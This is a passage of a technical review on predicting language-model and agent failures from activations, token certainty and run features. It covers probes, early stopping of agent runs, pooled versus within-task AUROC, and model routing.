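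Researchers could separate the two explanations for a low early score by sampling many continuations from each partial attempt to estimate its chance of success. If these chances differ widely between attempts at the same problem and the probe does not follow them, the probe is missing differences that already exist. If the chances hardly differ, there is little for the probe to detect at that stage.

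### Certainty at the start and end of an answer

A model's certainty about its next token is a simpler signal than a probe, and it shows how early and late information differ. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured it for five reasoning models on mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond. One of their measures, the logit gap, is

log p₁ − log p₂₀

where p₁ and p₂₀ are the probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token. The gap is large when the model strongly favours one token. They averaged it over every token of an answer.

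On average, 99.05% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. The logit gap ranked the correct answer higher in 80.1% of these pairs, but in only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question. Because so few pairs came from the same question, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 80.1% for different questions. It would have been about the same even if the logit gap had ranked answers to the same question no better than chance.

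Part of this difference arises because a model may solve some questions every time and others never. Such questions are easy to separate, and they contribute only to the comparison between questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For the comparison between questions, they now measured how well average certainty predicted which of two questions the model solved more often. The between-question score fell from 0.740 to 0.666, while the average within-question AUROC was 0.615 (higher than 0.583 because each question now counted equally). The remaining difference was no longer statistically clear for the logit gap, but it was clear for two of the four certainty measures.

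The two kinds of information also appeared at different points in the answer. Certainty over the opening tokens already indicated which questions a model would tend to get right, and using more than about 1,000 tokens helped little. Among answers to the same question, certainty over the opening tokens barely separated correct from incorrect ones, and certainty over an equal number of closing tokens did better. When Zhou and colleagues used only the tokens of the final answer, the average within-question AUROC was 0.633. Results varied widely between models. Over complete answers, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

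The researchers used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample for each question, which cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. This reduction depends on early certainty carrying information about the question. They also used late certainty, giving more weight in the vote to answers with high certainty over their last 500 tokens. This raised accuracy by about one point compared with an ordinary majority vote, a gain that depends on telling one answer from another.

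### A positive result from the first 48 tokens

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* provides the best evidence for an early signal about the attempt itself. Its main subject is Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to use a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It answered each puzzle four times. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of each answer, and the study excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

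In a set of 1,164 puzzles, the study found 73 held-out pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of these pairs (interval 64% to 83%). A baseline that used the puzzle's features and token probabilities did so in 52%. The probe's results were similar on all 237 pairs in the set (71%) and on 209 pairs from an earlier set of puzzles (68%).

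However, the same information was also in the text. A simple classifier that weighed the words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, and DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, did so in 72%. Some text-based models did worse than the probe, which clearly beat a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full set of pairs. But if a word-based classifier does as well as the probe, the result gives no reason to think the activations held information unavailable to an outside observer.

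The signal seems to depend on how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt stated a conclusion first. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, which is about chance. It may have learned to recognise when the model is about to answer too quickly. That would help predict failure, but it is different from detecting an error in the reasoning. The short, failed attempts in Bulut's data are a more extreme case of the same pattern.

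It is uncertain whether the result holds elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval that included chance, perhaps because timing hardly distinguished right from wrong answers there. The earlier figure of 57% came from a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, on the same puzzles. That figure was also compatible with chance, and most of the model's opening tokens contained little reasoning.

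### An error signal from the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that models detect their own reasoning errors but express confidence anyway. On MATH problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether a finished solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.95. A probe that used only the first step reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step.

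Both probe figures are pooled across problems. The model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution comes from two different problems. The first-step probe could therefore have been detecting the problem's difficulty, which would be the same at the first step as at the last. On the 89 solutions used to compare steps, a probe on the full solution did hardly better than the first-step probe (0.80 against 0.79). One would expect a larger improvement if the signal tracked errors as they occurred. The word classifier doesn't rule out difficulty either, because it used only the first step of the solution, while the activations also depend on the problem.

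Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 of the problems had both. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If both groups of scores are roughly normal and equally spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, right solutions had higher average error scores than wrong ones, but with just 14 usable problems the difference was not significant.

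So there is some evidence of a signal about the attempt, but it is far weaker than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests. Another experiment in the same paper supports this by using the probe to choose the solution with the lowest error score from up to 12 attempts at a problem. The chosen solution was right about as often as one picked at random, ranging from two percentage points worse to six better. With 12 solutions, a majority vote reached 75% accuracy for both models tested, while the probe reached 62% and 70%.

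Yuan and colleagues count this among their evidence that the signal can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. But to choose among finished solutions, the probe only has to identify one that is right. For about 90% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was correct, so a probe with a within-problem AUROC near 0.95 should have done much better.

### Once the answer is partly written

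Later in an attempt, a probe can score well by checking an answer the model has already given. In an earlier version of the looped-model study's test, the probe used everything before the line labelled as the final answer. Of 1,557 answers audited, 56% already contained the correct conclusion before that line. A high score on that test could therefore reflect forecasting, checking a stated answer, or both.

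Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, called denoising, so a rough version of the whole output exists before any of it is final. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had six of these models write several short programs for each task, then compared programs that passed their tests with programs for the same task that failed. The best within-problem AUROC for each model was between about 0.68 and 0.82. A further experiment with DiffuCoder-7B gave 0.84.

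These figures are much higher than those for the first tokens of a mathematical solution, but the probes averaged activations over the tokens of the program, taken from the last denoising step for DiffuCoder. The probe seems to have responded to what the program did as well as how it looked. When Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", the probe still separated passing from failing versions, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. These results are evidence about checking code, but they provide little evidence about whether the failure was predictable before the model wrote the code.

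The activations also gave little advantage over the model's output probabilities. For DiffuCoder, the probe and the entropy of the model's predictions both had an AUROC of 0.84. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored 0.68 and the probability the model gave the program scored 0.70. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 tasks, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, so the true AUROCs are probably somewhat lower.

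In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) tested how well probes predicted correctness during denoising in two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.67–0.71 before denoising to 0.78–0.82 at the end. It generally rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on reasoning and programming tasks. Each problem had only one output, so all these figures are pooled across problems. On most tasks, a probe on the prompt in an ordinary Qwen model did about as well as the probes did before denoising, and Chiu and Liu attribute this initial signal to the difficulty of the prompt.

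The later gain is more likely to involve the attempt, because the problem doesn't change during denoising, but difficulty might also become easier to detect as the output takes shape. Chiu and Liu tested the early signal more directly by starting five outputs for each prompt, scoring them after one denoising step and finishing only the highest-scoring one. This improved accuracy by 0.0%. They tested this only on a task that required structured data in a set format, where the signal was strong from the start and hardly grew. They did not try choosing later on a reasoning task, where it would have had a better chance of working.

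In models that write step by step, the signal also strengthens near an answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divided a model's reasoning into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer and trained a probe to predict whether that answer would be correct. Activations from earlier in a chunk were already informative, but those from just before the answer were the most informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations in a reasoning model's correct and incorrect solutions differed most near the end. The paper compares averages over correct and incorrect runs, so some of that difference may come from differences between the problems in each group.

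The intermediate-answer probes are harder to dismiss as detectors of difficulty, since a single attempt can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers. Bulut still predicts that adding a question-only baseline and comparing attempts at the same problem would substantially reduce the probes' reported advantage. Testing this would require several attempts per problem, with activations taken before the model states each answer. Comparing the probes with a text classifier given the same tokens would then show whether the activations contain information beyond what the model has already written.

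## Predicting failure in agent runs, and the decisions a prediction supports

A language model can also work as an agent, taking a series of actions to carry out a task such as fixing a bug or buying a product. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching a website. A program called the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. An agent run is the whole sequence of these turns, from the task to the point where the model stops or reaches a limit.

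A run can use thousands of tokens, and the operator often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% across seven agent frameworks. Stopping a run that will fail would free its remaining tokens for another attempt or another task. Whether a probe can guide that decision depends on what it detects. If the agent nearly always fails the task, the operator has a reason not to start, whereas if the current run has gone wrong, the operator may have a reason to stop and try again.

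### Stopping runs in two simple environments

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings from using hidden-state probes to stop agent runs. The study used two text environments: TextCraft, where the agent makes a target item by following multi-step recipes, and WebShop, where it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. The researchers recorded 800 runs in each environment for each of three open-weight models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

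After each of the first six turns, a separate logistic regression probe uses the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run will fail. Each probe is trained on the runs still in progress at that turn. In TextCraft, the AUROC after the first turn was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first turn to 0.90 after the third, while the probes for Llama-3.2-3B were not very informative until after the second turn.

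The system stops a run if the probe's failure score exceeds a threshold. Stopping a run that would have succeeded is the worse mistake, so the researchers set a target for recall, here the share of eventually successful runs that the system lets finish. Repeated checks make recall harder to control. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers searched 46,656 combinations of strictness settings for the six checks. They chose the combination that saved the most tokens among those that met the recall target on validation tasks with some margin, and they call the result a cascade.

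With a recall target of 90%, the cascade saved 60% of generated tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, compared with 40% for the best single check. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the cascade saved 55% and the best single check saved 8%. The cascade saved 25% to 47% in the other four combinations of model and environment. In the harder ALFWorld environment, with a 95% target, it saved only 11% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2% for Qwen3-1.7B, which had few successful runs from which to set thresholds.

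Guaranteeing high recall with 95% confidence also requires many successful runs. Even if a cascade lets all *n* successful runs in a new sample finish, the 95% lower bound on its true recall is only 0.05^(1/n). With 114 successes, that bound is 97.4%, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

A probe of the agent's activations saved more tokens than a monitor of its visible behaviour. At the 95% target, the probe saved 42% of tokens both for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft and for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while the monitor saved 25% and 10% respectively. But the monitor used only five features, which were two averages of token probability, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and a count of earlier error messages. None of these describes what the task requires, which the activations can represent, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe's advantage came from the state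 of the run or from recognising the task.

Ruan and colleagues could check this with their existing data, because the agents attempted each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times. They tested the probes on new tasks but report only pooled AUROCs. When every task has the same number of attempts, the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task cannot exceed one divided by the number of tasks. After the first turn, that limit is 1% in TextCraft and 0.5% in WebShop. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.86 while performing at chance within tasks.

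The rise in WebShop looks more like information about the run, because the request stays the same from turn to turn, but it could still reflect task difficulty. A request that the shop can hardly satisfy may become recognisable only when the agent's first search brings up a page of products, and every attempt at that request might look equally hopeless by the third turn. The rise could also occur because the set of runs still in progress changes between turns. Only a within-task AUROC would separate these explanations.

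Stopping runs that are predicted to fail saves tokens whether the probe reads the model's own coming failure or the difficulty of the task. If the agent always fails certain tasks, stopping every attempt at them saves tokens without losing any successful runs. But an operator who could recognise such tasks in advance would save more by not starting them.

### Predicting the result before the run

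Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an agent will solve a programming task without using anything from the run. They fit the simplest IRT formula to public records of which agents solved which tasks, then use ridge regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. These features are an embedding from an open-weight language model and another model's ratings on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the formula.

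Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that this method has an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Because the formula has no δ term, none of the 0.841 can come from one agent's peculiar pattern of failures. Some of it may come from differences in ability among the agents, which the test appears to pool.

The full method also uses the reference solution and the tests, which an operator would not have for a new problem. When the problem statement was the only task information, the AUROC was 0.786. That is still close to the 0.81 and 0.86 that first-turn probes reached in TextCraft, though the tasks and agents are too different for a direct comparison.

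### Many runs at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected public datasets in which the same agent attempts the same task several times. They call each pairing of a model with a task a unit, and compare successes with failures within it. The table gives AUROCs on three of these datasets for predictors that use visible features of a run's opening turns. The predictors use the first two to five turns for SWE-agent and the first two to twenty for SWE-rebench.

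| Dataset | Models | Runs | Tasks | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

More than 99.93% of success–failure pairs crossed units. As in the researchers' Django example, a score that ignores the run can then do very well. Their "difficulty oracle" gives each run the failure rate of the same model's other runs at the same task. On the SWE-agent data, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.500. (The paper's abstract gives 0.945 as the oracle's highest score, but its text reports 0.974 for SWE-rebench.)

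Like Bulut's score based on a model's other answers, the oracle reflects δ as well as shared difficulty. LiveClawBench labels each task with a difficulty tier and a domain, and these labels are a better guide to shared difficulty because they are the same for all 17 models. They predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 from knowing only which model was running.

Features of the current run added little to failure predictions based on a good estimate of the model's failure rate on the task. On LiveClawBench, the results of the model's other runs at the same task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features of the complete current run gave 0.726, and combining them with the other runs' results gave 0.923.

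Other researchers' monitors did no better early in a run. EarlyEval, a system for predicting failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had taken any action, but its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52. A rebuilt version of Automata, which summarises a run as movements between a small number of states, had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. Its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

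### Hidden states in two coding agents

These monitors use the visible run, so they could miss signs of a coming failure that appear only in the activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. They fed the saved tokens back through each model and fitted linear probes to the last token's activations after one, three, five and ten turns.

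For Laguna-XS.2, the average within-task AUROC was 0.513, and no combination of layer and turn was significantly above chance. The results from the 142 tasks with both successes and failures make a true AUROC of 0.554 or higher unlikely, but they do not rule out 0.53. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average was 0.509 over 174 such tasks. One combination of layer and turn reached 0.551 and remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

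In the Laguna-XS.2 data, a baseline that used only the token's position, the logarithm of that position and the number of turns had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe. The gap was 0.03 to 0.09 across all the numbers of turns tested. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance. The amount of text so far evidently helped to identify hard tasks, perhaps because some software projects produce longer files and error messages than others.

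Training the probes on pairs of attempts at the same task, as He and colleagues did for some of their probes in mathematics, might have revealed a stronger signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on same-task comparisons with the SWE-agent data, but only with visible features, and the within-task AUROC was still only 0.53 to 0.55 over the first five turns.

### Later turns and weaker agents

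The signal gets stronger as a run continues. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise cannot come from short runs dropping out. Some working systems already wait for this later information. FailFast–RestartSmart, which stops and restarts coding runs, ignores alarms during the first 20 steps, and its reported token savings are 15% to 20%.

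Some results that appear to show early prediction use information from later in the run. Automata's published evaluation made predictions after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. An operator cannot do this because a run's length is unknown until it ends. Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 at the one-quarter point, compared with 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. Predicting from the final length alone gave 0.614.

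Failures were also easier to detect in weaker agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.83, while the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The figures for individual models are rough because the dataset has only about 1,000 same-task pairs across all models. The SWE-agent data show a smaller difference in the same direction. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

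The small agents that Ruan and colleagues tested may therefore provide a real early signal about the run, even though the two coding agents showed almost none. But if weaker agents are easier to monitor in general, the savings measured on small models will be larger than an operator could get with a stronger one.

### Run length and silent failures

A complete run should offer the most evidence of failure, but it also offers more shortcuts for predicting it. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 complete runs in which Llama 3.1 8B used software tools to serve simulated airline and shop customers. Only 64 succeeded. Most failures were silent, meaning the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human without a crash or warning.

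The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.72, and transcript length alone with 0.64. Failing transcripts tended to be longer than successful ones in the airline runs (0.74) but slightly shorter in the shop runs (0.46). A detector that learned to predict failure from length on the airline runs would therefore do slightly worse than chance on the shop runs.

The researchers' own detector needs no examples of failure. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each activation over successful runs only. At step *t*, with activations *h* in *d* dimensions, it measures

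z(t) = ‖(h(t) − μ)/σ‖ / √d

and scores the run by its largest z, which comes from its most unusual step. This had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for a similar distance based on a text embedding of the transcript. After the researchers removed the linear effect of log transcript length from both scores, the figures were 0.68 and 0.54. Length therefore accounted for more than a third of the detector's performance above chance, but the activations kept a clear lead over the text.

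The size of that lead depended partly on which model played the customer. In a separate set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the text embedding scored 0.81 and the activations 0.78. With an open-weight model in that role and the agent's settings unchanged, the text embedding fell to 0.55 while the activations scored 0.81. The lead was also smaller for failures with no tool errors, where the activations scored 0.62 and the text 0.58, with widely overlapping intervals.

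These results concern detecting failures after they happen, and they too are pooled across tasks. The 660 runs repeat the same tasks, so a within-task comparison is possible, although with 64 successes it would be imprecise. Without that comparison, the activations might be unusual because the run went wrong or because the customer's request was unlike those the agent can handle.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if 5% of runs fail and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If only 1% fail, the share drops to 6%. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

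### When stopping a run pays

Suppose an agent solves a task on 30% of attempts, and each attempt costs 100,000 tokens. After 20,000 tokens, the operator can let the run continue or start again. A new attempt offers a 30% chance of success for 100,000 tokens. Continuing costs only 80,000 more, so it is the better use of tokens unless this run's chance of success has fallen below

0.30 × 80,000/100,000 = 0.24

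A score that depends only on the task leaves the estimate at 30%, so it can never justify restarting the same task, however accurate it is. It could justify switching to an easier task, but the operator could have made that choice before using the first 20,000 tokens.

A weak monitor of the run would rarely change the decision either. If scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal variance, a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would put only about 5% of runs below the 24% mark, compared with 58% for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90.

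Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picks a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The policy receives the run's result, and the run's tokens count against the budget. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible.

The choice of tasks greatly affected how many were solved. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when the policy took them in rotation. It solved 167 when the policy ranked tasks by Laguna-XS.2's success rate divided by Qwen's average token cost, and 173 when an oracle used Qwen's own success rates. Part of the gain came from knowing the token costs. The researchers calculated these from Qwen's complete record, and an operator would not have them for new tasks.

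Another model's results were almost as good as Qwen's own for allocating the budget here because the same tasks were mostly difficult for both models. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across tasks. This will not hold for every pair of models. On SWE-rebench, an adaptive policy solved 46 tasks when it started from other agents' success rates, and 53 when it started with no information.

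Stopping runs was much less useful than allocation. On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the researchers used Automata after five turns to decide which runs to stop. Without task selection, this solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation did, and no more than taking tasks in rotation. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

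The researchers simulated monitors with different levels of accuracy to find out how accurate one would have to be for early stopping to help. On the Laguna-XS.2 tasks, stopping after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million. With a small budget, the policy probably uses most of the tokens on tasks that the agent usually solves, which leaves few runs that would fail and could be stopped early.

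These thresholds depend on the tasks, the budget and the decision to stop at the fifth turn, and they come from replayed runs, not a live system. They do not conflict with the 60% saving in TextCraft, because Ruan and colleagues compared their cascade with letting every run finish, not with a policy that chooses tasks well. To compare it with such a policy, they could replace the probe's score with the failure rate of the other seven attempts at the same task. If the cascade then saved about as many tokens, the probe would be useful mainly for recognising hard tasks.

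### Choosing between models

An operator with several models needs to know how much more likely one is to succeed than another, and whether the difference is worth the price. Knowing the shared difficulty of a task can help even if no model has strengths of its own. Suppose a weaker model has ability 0, a stronger one has ability 2, and every δ is zero.

| Difficulty of the question (b) | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gain |
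|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Paying for the stronger model makes sense mainly for the middle question, and a router could learn this from difficulty alone. If the two models had equal ability and price, however, the operator could use only differences in δ, not difficulty, to choose between them.

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router from their pre-generation probes. The pool contained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings, which counted as three models. Each had its own probe, trained on its own activations and results. For a question *x*, the router picks the model with the highest value of

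p̂(x) − κ·c

where p̂(x) is the probe's estimate of that model's chance of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ sets how much the operator cares about cost. With κ = 0.2, for example, a model with a cost of 1 must be at least 18 percentage points more likely to succeed than one with a cost of 0.1.

On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting while costing about 70% less. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, it matched that model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. The paper reports a 37% saving, but those prices give 34%. On GSM8K, the router settled on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting for about a seventh of the price. The models' average accuracy and cost are enough to make that choice, without a prediction for each question.

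The 70% figure is one point on a curve traced by varying κ, which an operator would have to choose in advance. The costs in the routing rule also cover only the models' output, although the probes require the models in the pool to process each question first. Even so, the probes supported a useful decision.

The probes' usefulness for routing does not show whether they read a model's own coming failure or the difficulty of the task. The pool ranges from a cheap 7-billion-parameter model to an expensive reasoning setting, and difficulty shared across models helps routing most when the range is this wide. The router beat one based on IRT, but the IRT router estimated difficulty from another model's text embeddings, so its estimates may have been worse.

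A better control would replace the five probes with a single difficulty estimate for each question, based on the activations of all the models in the pool. It would then use a separate curve for each model to convert this estimate into a chance of success, keeping the questions in the same order for every model. If the router saved as much at the same accuracy, shared difficulty would be enough to explain the result. If it saved less, the original probes probably contained information about how the models differ.

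That information might still be available from outside a model, for example if the model is known to be weak at geometry. To test this, the researchers could train external probes on one model's activations to predict the success of every model in the pool, then repeat the test with each model as the source. If none of these routers matched the original, the savings would depend partly on information found only in each model's own activations. If one did, the operator could run the router with less compute, because only one model would have to process each question before the choice.
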